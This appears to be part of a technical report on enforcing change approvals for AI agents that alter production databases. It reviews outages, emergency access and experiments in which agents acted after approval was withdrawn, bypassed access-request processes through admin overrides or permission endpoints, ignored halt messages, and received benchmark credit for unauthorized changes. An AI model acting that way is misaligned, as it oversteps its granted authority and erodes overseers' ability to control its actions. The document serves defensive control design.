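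Exempting critical components from the check prevents some of these loops, but people can easily miss a critical component. For example, according to Gatekeeper, a minor configuration object may serve as the lock that decides which copy of a program is in charge. *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes design proposal, instead has the API server load some admission rules from files on its own machine. These rules can't refer to other objects in the cluster, because those may not be available at startup.

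For orders-db, the company should list every system the gateway needs in order to answer, including the ticketing tool, tickets-db, the login service and the network's name service. Each system needs a repair route that works while that system is down. The team can test these routes by switching the systems off one at a time in a test environment. Agents shouldn't be able to remove the gateway's check themselves, even to break a deadlock, because that would in effect exempt them from every rule.

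### Google Cloud, June 2025

A fault in a checking service can also block far more than the requests it was meant to check. Google Cloud's Service Control checks that each request to its programming interfaces is authorized and within quota. The service failed worldwide on 12 June 2025, according to a Google incident report reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, so the gradual release never tested it. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

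Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. But in the large us-central1 region, the restarting servers all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that one customer was affected for 2 hours and 56 minutes, with some services completely down. Google's status page also failed, which delayed the company's first public notice by about an hour.

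When CHG-1042 was missing a field, Cedar skipped the rule and denied one call. In Google's outage, blank fields stopped Service Control, the component that made the decisions, which affected every customer. Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where the usual harm is that a customer exceeds a limit for a while. Google didn't specify whether authorization checks would also fail open, which could give people access to data they have no right to see.

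Any company with many agents could face the same slow recovery, because hundreds of them retrying as soon as the ticketing tool returns may bring it down again. Google's remedy is randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer after every failure and adds a random delay.

### Meta, October 2021

Meta, then called Facebook, had the opposite problem when its audit tool let through a command that disconnected its whole backbone, the network that links its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command was part of routine maintenance and was meant to assess the backbone's available capacity. A bug prevented the audit tool from blocking it.

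Facebook's DNS servers are designed to withdraw from the internet when they can't reach the company's data centres. They all did so, and users could no longer find the site. Richard (2022) reports in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the outage lasted about six hours.

Facebook's separate emergency network was also down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the tools engineers use to investigate outages. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where physical security and hardened equipment slowed them further. Janardhan, who wrote Facebook's account, thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

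The company declined to add to its account when Communications of the ACM asked for details of the audit tool, so it is unclear whether the tool judged the command safe or failed to judge it at all. Either way, the 99.40% figure covers only the time when a check gives no answer, so it excludes this kind of failure, even though a wrong answer can do more damage than no answer.

### Emergency changes and emergency access

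When orders-db breaks at night, an engineer may have no time for the usual approval. An emergency change lets a duty manager approve a short request within minutes. The gateway checks that request like any other, so emergency changes work only while the ticketing tool is running.

Emergency access, often called break-glass access, avoids the state check altogether. Because it removes a safeguard when people are tired and in a hurry, the company should settle its limits in advance:

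| Question | A possible rule for orders-db |
|---|---|
| Who may invoke it? | The on-call database engineer, with a second engineer's agreement |
| What does it cover? | orders-db and tickets-db, but not their backups or the gateway's policy |
| When does it expire? | After 60 minutes, or earlier if the engineer ends it |
| Whom does it alert? | The database team lead and the security team, by a service that doesn't depend on the ticketing tool |
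| What does it record? | Every command, in a log outside the engineer's control |
| Who reviews it? | The database team, at its next weekly meeting |

Google requires a second person's approval even for emergency access to its most critical services, except in lockouts. Requests for access to sufficiently sensitive services must also refer to an ongoing emergency. Temporary grants typically last less than a day, and somebody later reviews each grant for the most sensitive roles.

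Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting emergency access to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use and testing the route regularly. They also warn that a log entry that someone opened an interactive session shows little about what the person did there. Emergency access to orders-db should therefore still go through the gateway when the gateway is working. The gateway can skip the ticket lookup but still check the engineer's identity and the target, and log each command.

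The emergency route must also keep working when other systems fail. If it relies on the company's usual single sign-on, it will fail whenever single sign-on does. Google calls short-lived credentials a "time bomb" in a long outage because they may expire before the fault is fixed, but longer-lived credentials are riskier if stolen. Google also makes practice part of on-call work, since engineers under stress may not remember how to use a tool they have never needed.

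### An agent and an outage at 03:00

At 03:00 on Sunday, orders-db stops accepting new orders. The on-call engineer is asleep. An agent that monitors the database concludes that the main server has failed and proposes a failover, which would replace the main database with a standby copy. No change request covers the failover, so the agent would need emergency access.

The main reason to let the agent invoke it is speed. The agent can read the logs and act in a minute or two, while the engineer has to wake up, log in and understand the problem. The shop loses orders in the meantime. An engineer who has just woken up may also choose the wrong repair. A person can review the agent's decision in the morning as easily as the engineer's.

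The main objection is that the agent would decide for itself when the rules no longer apply. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume to fix a credentials problem. If an agent like that were allowed emergency access, it could treat any obstacle as an emergency, including a denial from the gateway. A message planted in a log or ticket might also convince it that there is an emergency. Barrett and colleagues note that a second approver deters employees from malicious changes partly because they risk discipline, which an agent doesn't. And if the company runs many copies of the same agent, one misleading alert could cause them all to use emergency access at once.

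A rough calculation shows how the answer depends on the repair. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to wake the engineer, the agent's proposal is right 95% of the time, and the engineer would catch the other 5%:

```
average time saved by acting at once  =  0.95 × 15 minutes  =  14.25 minutes
average time lost to wrong repairs    =  0.05 × extra outage from a wrong repair

break-even extra outage  =  14.25 / 0.05  =  285 minutes, or 4.75 hours
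```

These figures are invented, and real engineers don't catch every mistake. But if a wrong repair would only lose another half hour, the agent should probably go ahead. Restarting a stuck process may qualify. A wrong failover could be much worse. If the main server is still running behind a broken network link, both copies may accept orders, and the team could spend days reconciling them. If the standby's data is out of date, the latest orders may be lost.

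The agent therefore shouldn't be able to invoke general emergency access on its own. It can wake the engineer, collect the evidence and prepare the exact command, so the engineer only has to check and approve it. The gateway should add its own readings from the monitoring system, because a half-asleep engineer may otherwise approve any diagnosis that is stated confidently. If the engineer doesn't respond within five minutes, the system should call the next person on the rota.

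### Pre-approved repairs

If the company can foresee a repair, it doesn't have to choose between waking someone and giving the agent emergency access. It can approve the repair in advance as a standard change, when the database team has time to consider what could go wrong. A template for the failover might read:

| Field | What the template allows |
|---|---|
| Operation | Make the standby the main copy of orders-db |
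| Trigger | The monitoring system has reported failed writes for three minutes, from two locations |
| Conditions | The standby has every confirmed order, and the old main server is shut off |
| Limit | Once in 24 hours |
| Notice | The gateway wakes the on-call engineer as the failover starts |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |

The agent can propose the failover, but other systems must supply the evidence that the trigger has occurred and the conditions are met. The gateway keeps a signed copy of the template and its own count of uses, so the repair can go ahead while the ticketing tool is down. The repair then depends on the monitoring system instead. If that system gives no reading, the gateway denies the call and pages the engineer.

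Similarly, Google teams that used to log in to machines to run a few known commands from a playbook now use narrow interfaces that offer only those operations. When no playbook covers a failure, staff can still run other commands once a second person approves them.

Reviews of emergency access can show which tasks need new templates. Barrett and colleagues write that a task that requires emergency access often needs a safer routine method. If engineers have used emergency access three times this quarter to clear the same full disk, the company should write a template for clearing it that fixes in advance the folder and the minimum age of files to delete.

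A template can still be wrong for a particular fault. The limit is one failover in 24 hours because a database that fails again an hour later probably has a problem that switching servers doesn't fix, and the engineer should decide what to do next.

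## What agents do when permission is refused or withdrawn

If the gateway refuses a second failover within 24 hours, the database is still broken and the agent's task is unfinished. The agent may report the problem, repeat the call, or look for another way to finish. An agent that loses the approval for CHG-1042 halfway through its work has the same options, but it may not notice the loss.

### When approval disappears mid-task

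In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 invented tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a local service. Santos-Grueiro instructed the models to make the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held.

The agent read the records, prepared the change and then wrote it. When its first preparation or write returned, the test software withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on, such as the version of a record. Each task ran with two such alterations, giving 36 runs per model in each of three arrangements. In the first, the agent received no signal. In the second, the result of the preparation step included a factual notice of what had changed. In the third, the agent had a tool for checking the status, but nothing prompted it to do so.

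Nothing outside the model enforced the rule in these runs. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed its task by making a change it no longer had permission to make:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it checked the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
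| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused 107 of its 288 runs in the whole study, under a cyber-misuse category that also catches harmless security work. The interface refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs aren't a random sample.

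The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of their tools could reveal that the test software had withdrawn the approval or closed their route to the change. Any agent that finished the task in those runs did so without permission. In the other 14 runs, the agents could have found the problem by reading a record again or waiting for a step to finish. The models still went ahead without permission in most of these: GPT in 8, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11, Gemma in 13, and Fable in 6 of its 11 answered runs.

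The notice helped every model. With it, GPT found an authorized way to finish in 11 runs and made no change in 24. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change, with the notice arriving before any write. In 22 such pairs, Qwen's unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3.

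These counts can't show how often agents act on withdrawn approvals in real companies, because the tasks were synthetic and each ran only once per condition. But the differences, 25 versus 1 for GPT and 30 versus 0 for Sonnet, are too large to be due to chance.

### Good work without permission

The same models also did the bug-fixing tasks described earlier, on Requests, a widely used Python library. The release instructions named a command for checking the approval status and told the agent to publish to staging, which had its own approval, if it lost approval for production. Without an approval check, all 12 production releases from GPT, Fable and Sonnet went through after approval had been withdrawn, while none did when there was a check.

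In the 12 protected runs with a silent withdrawal, no agent used the status command before its first attempt to publish. After the refusal, 11 published to staging and one stopped. A company would want this behaviour, but the instructions had told the agents what fallback to use, so it's unclear whether they would have chosen an acceptable one themselves. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, but 22 of the others hit the execution limit, so their failure to publish isn't evidence that they recognized the withdrawal.

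A benchmark can give full credit to an agent that acts after its permission is withdrawn. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, and its official scorer compares the final database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that could be withdrawn. When the permission was withdrawn just before the first change and nothing enforced it, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in all 12 of their runs, and the scorer gave every run full credit. Each model that received a notice of the withdrawal did not make the change.

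*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* calls for benchmarks in which permissions change during a task. These would count blocked requests separately from violations that an agent carried out, because otherwise an agent whose forbidden change was blocked would look the same as one that succeeded. They would also count permitted plans that the access check wrongly rejected.

### Recovery and persistence

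Santos-Grueiro also ran the 18 tasks with the rule enforced at the moment of the write. In 42 of the 108 runs per model in which something changed, the agent still had a legitimate way to finish, such as completing a missing step or correcting the target. GPT found it in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable succeeded in every one of the 42 that its provider answered. In the other 66 runs, the approval or the route was permanently gone, and the right response was to stop.

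Agents recovered better from a refusal when they read the ticket before acting again. In a set of ticket-editing tasks in LangChain, Qwen tended to resend the refused write. In 20 runs of a related test, the other four models read the ticket first after every refusal, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

Agents persist longer when a refusal has no explanation. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with and without restrictions that companies commonly impose. The strictest setting allowed connections only to listed network addresses, made system files read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. A blocked action simply failed, for example with a bare "403" error. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the runs ended as follows:

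| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents hardly ever gave up sooner when restricted. Runs that met the network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials. Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks where the typical cost had roughly tripled. They attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as building software from source when the agent couldn't download it.

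These agents' workarounds stayed within the restrictions, the benchmark rewarded success, and the agents had nobody to ask. But no workaround is acceptable when an approval on orders-db is missing. An agent with the same habits would either waste time until it hit a limit or find a route that the company had forgotten to close.

The prospect of a delay can be enough for an agent to bypass the approval process before anyone refuses it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes a test of an agent whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried the endpoint that changes permissions. Nobody had told it to, and nobody was attacking it. This is a single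 anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't name the model or give the number of tests.

An outage can have the same effect. In one run in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), the normal tool for correcting an article's details was unavailable, so the agent used an administrator's override that bypassed the editorial checks. After the researchers intervened, the agent noted that its user was not an administrator and filed a correction request instead. An agent working on orders-db shouldn't have such an override, because it might try to use it when the ticketing tool is down.

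### How the agent learns of a withdrawal

A status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs of the service study, but did not use it before publishing in the bug-fixing tasks. Sending notice of a permission change with the next tool result is safer. If the agent sends a write together with the steps that prepare for it, the runtime should also hold the write back so that any notice can arrive before the write runs.

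An agent may still overlook or disregard the message. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents, mostly running older models, comply when a server asks them to stay away or to stop. When a login notice prohibited automated access, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.

Stopping an agent that had already started was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were checking a server's health when a halt message arrived. In 20 runs, the message appeared at the end of a command's output, and neither model mentioned it. In another 20 runs, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the models acknowledged it every time but finished the check anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the message was in the command output.

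Santos-Grueiro's notices also arrived with a tool's result but worked much better. The models were newer, and their instructions contained a rule that made the notice relevant. A halt order in the output of a disk-space command may instead look like stray text or an attacker's planted instruction, which an agent ought to ignore. The agent's instructions should therefore explain what a withdrawal notice from the gateway looks like and what it means.

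But the company shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. Munirathinam also had the program that runs the agent watch for the halt message and end the run itself. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, while the agents stopped voluntarily in 28 of 120. The program stops every run by design, because the model gets no further turn once the message arrives. This method works only for agents that run inside such a program.

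The notice should also state the current decision, not just the latest event. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on pairs of cases in which somebody withdrew the same permission, but in one case a second, independent permission still allowed the action. Given a short extract from the event log, each model judged both cases correctly in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the models also received a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the current request, each judged 15 or 16 pairs correctly.

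Some of that gap comes from missing information, because a short extract can leave out the permission that decides the case. A notice about CHG-1042 could have the same problem. If it reads only "the deputy withdrew approval at 22:05", the agent may stop even though the team lead's approval is still enough. With "Migration 0187 is still allowed", the agent doesn't have to infer whether it still has permission.

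### What a denial should say

In Windley's modified agent loop, a denial sometimes includes the reason and a hint about what would be allowed. The agent can then choose a safer action, seek approval or give up the goal.

*LEANGUARD* measures how much it helps to explain a denial. Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, handled customer-service tasks. In one setup, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call broke and got a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% (from 34 actions to 48). Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance, and the largest model did slightly worse. Explanations seem to prevent many pointless retries and help agents complete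 a few more tasks, at least for models of this size.

*KAIJU* (2026) argues against telling a model why a command was blocked, because the model can use the reason to rephrase the command, try another tool or test what the rule allows. In this design, the model plans once, the permission check runs afterwards, and a blocked step returns only a generic error.

The objection is sound for rules that search a command for forbidden text, because an agent that sees the forbidden phrase in a denial knows to avoid it. The objection is much weaker for state checks. An agent that learns that the change window opens at 22:00 can't move the window unless it has permission to edit the record. The gateway can therefore name the record and the condition that failed, while withholding any pattern it uses to detect dangerous commands.

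### When to retry, wait or stop

The denial should also make clear what kind of response is appropriate. Li and colleagues separate a call that breaks a rule, which their monitor denies, from one that lacks a permission the task may need, which goes to a reviewer. A state check needs a few more categories:

| What the gateway reports | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The window opens at 22:00 | Wait, and call once after that time |
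| The ticketing tool isn't responding | Retry a few times with growing delays, then report |
| The connection broke and the outcome is unknown | Ask the gateway for the outcome, and don't send a new request |
| The file differs from the approved one | Fetch the approved file, or ask for approval of the new one |
| The table has changed since the approval | Read it again and request a fresh approval |
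| The approver has withdrawn approval | Stop and report, or take an alternative that has its own approval |

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) considers a retry after a timeout justified only if there is proof that the first call did not run, or if the service guarantees that repeated requests with the same key take effect only once. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time. The gateway can avoid relying on the agent's choice by attaching the original request's key itself and offering the agent no other.

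Repeated denials need a limit, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one for its coding agent, Codex, whose riskier actions go to an automatic reviewer. The software ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. After a denial, Codex may continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and must otherwise stop and ask the user. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that Codex often finds such an alternative. The software reports timeouts separately, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

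In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions eventually triggers a permission prompt to the user. That suits a programmer working alone, but on orders-db the user may be the requester, who can't approve their own request.

An agent can also stop too readily. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the models could only commit a prepared change or abort it, and a flag showed when the basis for the change no longer held. Sonnet and Gemma committed none of the 215 flagged changes, GPT committed 4, and Qwen committed 207. But GPT also aborted all 54 changes that had nothing wrong with them, because the test didn't let it check again first. Sonnet aborted 32 of the 54, and Gemma 29. The name of the option to proceed, "safe_commit", may have contributed. A real agent should at least be able to ask the gateway whether an action is still allowed.

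### A denial for CHG-1042

Suppose the database team lead finds a fault in migration 0187 and withdraws approval at 22:05 on Saturday. The agent has been preparing since 22:00 and calls "apply_migration" at 22:10. The gateway fetches the record, the decision point returns deny, and nothing reaches orders-db. The gateway logs the call and returns this result:

```
decision:      deny
executed:      no
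reason:        approval withdrawn
record:        CHG-1042, withdrawn Saturday 22:05 UTC
retry:         only after a new approval
allowed now:   migration 0187 on the test copy
report to:     the requester of CHG-1042
```

The agent can see from the line "executed: no" that it has nothing to undo and needn't check whether the column exists. The "allowed now" line gives it something useful to do, as the staging release did in the bug-fixing tasks. The company has separately approved work on the test copy, and the gateway will check that call too.

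The agent should then tell the requester that it did not apply the migration, that orders-db is unchanged, and that the lead withdrew approval at 22:05. It may draft a revised request, but it should not file the same migration again and send it to the deputy, who may not know about the fault. Any new request for this migration should therefore show the withdrawal and the lead's reason.

If the agent calls "apply_migration" again, it gets the same answer. After the third denial in a row, the runtime ends the run and alerts the engineer responsible for the agent. If the lead approves a corrected file at 23:00, the gateway doesn't run the denied call from 22:10. The agent has to fetch the corrected file and make a new call, which goes through every check again before the window closes at midnight.

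## What the check costs and whether it prevents failures

The check works as intended when the gateway refuses migration 0187 because the team lead has withdrawn approval, but that doesn't mean orders-db will have fewer outages. A company that installs a state check usually hopes that agents will make only approved changes and that approved changes will cause less damage. The experiments described so far mostly address the first hope. The second depends on how good the approvals are, and most of the evidence about that comes from human teams.

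### A valid approval for a bad change

The KedgeFlow test in which an undesirable action went ahead illustrates the difference. The test policy normally let the agent take a server out of service only if a trusted reviewer had marked the request as approved. For this test, He and Yu deliberately made the policy permissive, and the agent removed the server. The gateway worked correctly, but the policy had authorized the wrong action.

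A change request can be as permissive as that policy. If CHG-1042 covered "any schema change on orders-db this weekend" and the team lead approved it, the gateway would let the agent delete the "orders" table.

### The 13% estimate

In 2020, Google estimated from an evaluation of its own outages that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of those it evaluated. The case study doesn't give the number of outages, the years they came from, or how the assessors decided that the project would have helped.

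"Prevented or mitigated" also combines outages that would never have happened with outages that would have been smaller. Some of the benefit may come from controls other than approval. For example, Google's proxies can slow server restarts, which limits the damage from a mistaken command even if a second person approved it. The 13% is therefore a reason to think that controls on production access can help, but it doesn't measure the effect of checking change requests, and it isn't based on AI agents.

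### Do approved changes fail less often?

The best-known research on this question comes from DORA (originally DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme at Google Cloud. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of people who work in software, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an external body, such as a change advisory board. Low performers deliver software slowly and have more trouble with it once it is live.

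Part of that result is unsurprising, since waiting for a board takes time and the ranking counts speed. But DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair. The data supported the hypothesis that more approvals might even increase failures by slowing releases, which leads teams to release less often and in larger batches that fail more.

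Accounts of DORA's earlier research differ, but none is good evidence that external approval prevents failures. The 2019 report describes heavyweight approval as negatively correlated with change failure rates, which read literally would mean fewer failures, but then cites earlier research as finding no evidence of fewer failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* says that a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, also called *Accelerate*, reports no correlation either way.

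These associations aren't good evidence that heavy approval causes failures either. They come from survey answers about human teams, and failures could instead lead to heavy approval. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, so some teams may have heavy approval because they were already in trouble.

*Implementing technology change*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, draws on companies' records as well as questionnaires. It covers more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 changes firms classed as major. Advisory boards were a main safeguard for major changes, but they approved more than 90% of those they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

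The higher failure rate doesn't show that the boards were ineffective, because major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without review. A 90% approval rate also doesn't prove that nobody read the requests. Engineers may prepare more carefully when they expect questions from a board, and a board may catch two changes that would conflict. But if a board approves every change, the gateway's check for approval has very little to enforce.

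Some evidence also supports formal change management. In the FCA's sample, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a strong correlation between effective change management and better availability. These are associations too, and firms with long-standing arrangements may be more stable in other ways. Forrester also found that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, didn't correlate with better availability or a lower failure rate.

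The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. Forrester objects to heavy procedures for low-risk changes. Each position is compatible with a state check, because the approval it looks up doesn't have to come from a board. A gateway can look up a colleague's approval in the code repository as easily as a manager's approval in a ticket.

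DORA's newer reports cover AI but don't establish whether approval makes agents' changes safer. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, associates AI use with faster delivery but also with more failed deployments and unplanned repairs. The survey predates current agents by more than a year. The most recent report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a guide to estimating financial returns. It warns that testing and change approval will have to handle more work as AI produces code faster.

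### Reviewer time

Suppose the company's agents propose 200 changes a day and a reviewer spends six minutes on each:

```
every change reviewed:       200 × 6 minutes  =  1,200 minutes  =  20 hours a day

85% approved in advance:     200 × 0.85       =  170 standard changes
                             200 − 170        =   30 changes to review
                              30 × 6 minutes  =  180 minutes    =   3 hours a day
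```

Twenty hours a day would take four people five hours each, and few engineers can do this work attentively for that long. Three hours is manageable, but the 30 remaining changes will probably be the difficult ones. At 15 minutes each, they would take seven and a half hours.

The saving also shrinks as agents do more. If the number of changes doubles to 400 and the share approved in advance stays at 85%, daily review time doubles to six hours. To keep it at three hours, the company would have to approve 92.5% in advance. It will be tempted to loosen the templates to get there, which would make its policy more like the permissive one in He and Yu's test.

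Many organisations already have more changes to review. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 82% of respondents said AI-driven development had increased the volume of updates to their cloud infrastructure, and only 37% enforced manual security reviews (Help Net Security, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, 2026). Palo Alto Networks sells products for this problem, so its figures are better evidence of the trend than of its exact size. A company could have an AI model approve some requests, but the model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

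### Waiting, batching and careless tickets

A change that needs approval or a window has to wait. If orders-db has one window a week, a change that is ready at a random moment waits three and a half days on average. That may not matter for a new column, but delaying a security fix leaves customers exposed for longer.

Waiting changes also pile up. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, and 20 of them go into Saturday's window:

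```
chance that at least one is faulty  =  1 − 0.98^20  =  about 33%
```

Batching the 20 changes doesn't add faults in this calculation, but it means that on Saturday night the team has to work out which change broke the shop, and undoing one may disturb another. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more success with their changes. Larger firms in its workshops objected that some changes are hard to divide, especially those that a new regulation requires by a fixed date.

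Waiting for a window is worthwhile when a change may interrupt service. If adding an optional column never locks the table for long, the company could let agents add such columns on any weekday and reserve Saturday night for work that customers would notice.

Tickets also get worse when people fill them in only because the gateway requires it. An engineer who files the same kind of request every week will copy last week's, including its risk rating and its plan for undoing the change. The gateway can check that the "rollback plan" field contains text, but not that anyone has tried the plan.

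More dangerously, repeated wrongful refusals can lead people to approve broader requests. If the gateway refuses a migration at 22:10 because somebody corrected a spelling mistake in the file, and the lead has gone to bed, the change waits another week. Next time, the engineer may leave out the file name and ask for "schema changes as needed". The lead, who has been woken up over spelling mistakes before, may agree. Every later check will then pass, and the company will have lost most of the protection even though the gateway is still on.

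The gateway takes work to run. The drawbacks Google lists for its proxies include maintenance, errors in the access policy, and resistance from engineers who would rather connect directly. Google gives teams ready-made policy templates to reduce those errors. The delay that checks add to each call is usually a smaller problem, but agents competing for one target can block each other, and an outage of the ticketing tool can stop approved work.

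### What auditors and security rules require

Some companies have to keep an approval process whether or not it reduces failures. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers changes in two controls:

- **CM-3, configuration change control.** The organisation decides which types of change to control. It reviews each proposed change of those types, considers the effects on security and privacy, and approves or rejects it. It must also record its decisions, implement the approved changes, keep records for a period that it chooses, and monitor the process.
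- **CM-5, access restrictions for change.** The organisation must define, document, approve and enforce the physical and logical restrictions on who can change the system.

A state check mainly serves CM-5, because it enforces an access restriction. Its log also provides evidence for CM-3 but can't replace the security review CM-3 requires. CM-3 lets the organisation choose which types of change to control, so it doesn't require a board meeting for every new column.

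The payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle card data. Requirement 6.5.1 in version 4.0 covers every change to production systems within the standard's scope. The company's procedures must include the reason for the change, a description of it, its security impact, documented approval by authorized parties, testing, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. If orders-db held card numbers, CHG-1042 would need all of these, and a status of "approved" would satisfy only the approval requirement.

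DORA names PCI DSS and NIST's wider risk-management framework as examples of rules that often require someone other than the author to approve a change. It argues that review by a colleague, instead of a manager outside the team, can meet this requirement if the company records who wrote and who approved each change and authenticates the approval.

Those records are less reliable when agents work under an engineer's name. Help Net Security reported that in the Palo Alto Networks survey, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens, and 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did. When one engineer's name appears twice in such a log, an auditor can't tell whether the engineer approved an agent's change. The agent's separate account on orders-db avoids this.

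### Choosing which actions to check

Looking up a record takes little effort, but creating one may take a person's time. Checking the freeze calendar needs no reviewer, so the company can do it for almost every write. The company should be more selective about requiring a separate approval for each action.

For that decision, it helps to compare the cost of a review with the damage it would be expected to avert. These figures are invented, and assume that the review catches every harmful call:

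```
expected saving per call  =  chance that the call is harmful × time to repair the damage

add an optional column:      1/1,000 × 20 hours  =   1.2 minutes
change a column's type:      1/200   × 60 hours  =  18 minutes
```

At six minutes a review, it is worth reviewing each change of column type, but not each new column. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which would weaken the case for review, and sales lost during an outage, which would strengthen it.

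How often a template is used doesn't affect the comparison for a single call, but it determines whether the template is worth writing. If the database team needs five hours to write and test a template that saves six minutes per use, the team recovers that time after 50 uses, which takes ten weeks at five uses a week. A template for a change the team makes twice a year would expire long before its 50th use, so the team might as well review those changes individually.

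An average is a poor guide to damage that nobody can repair. A one-in-a-million chance of deleting orders-db and all its backups may come to only a few minutes of expected loss per call, but the company might not survive it. Actions like that need individual approval whatever the calculation gives. For orders-db, this could lead to the following rules:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the team undo it? | Frequency | Control |
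|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read performance statistics | Very little | Nothing to undo | Hundreds a day | Standing permission |
| Restart a stuck reporting job | A late report | Yes | Several a day | Standing permission and the freeze calendar |
| Add an optional column | Moderate | Yes, until the shop uses it | Several a week | Standard change from a template |
| Change a column's type | Serious | Sometimes only from a backup | Monthly | Approval of the exact file, and a window |
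| Delete the database or its backups | Possibly fatal to the business | Perhaps not | Almost never | Two approvers, and a delay before deletion |

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes alike as a mistake, because reviewers then have too little attention left for the changes that need it. DORA recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. The company should put any unclassified action in the strictest suitable row until somebody has considered it, since an agent may find an operation that nobody thought to list.

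It also has to classify the combined effect of repeated actions. Blanking out one customer's delivery date is a small mistake, but an agent that does it 100,000 times has damaged the whole table, even though each call qualified for lenient treatment. A limit on the number of rows an agent may change in an hour would send the larger job to a reviewer.

### What to measure

The company can then find out whether its rules work. Four measures cover the operation of the check:

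| Measure | How to calculate it | What a high figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | Refused calls that had a valid approval, as a share of all calls with one | Old copies of records, or approvals tied to irrelevant details |
| Unapproved actions found later | Changes in the target's own log that no approval covers, per month | A route around the gateway, or a check that compares too little |
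| Emergency use | Emergency changes and uses of emergency access, as a share of all changes | Slow approval, or a repair that needs a template |
| Approval time | Time from filing to decision, for the typical request and the slowest tenth | Too few reviewers, or too many changes that need them |

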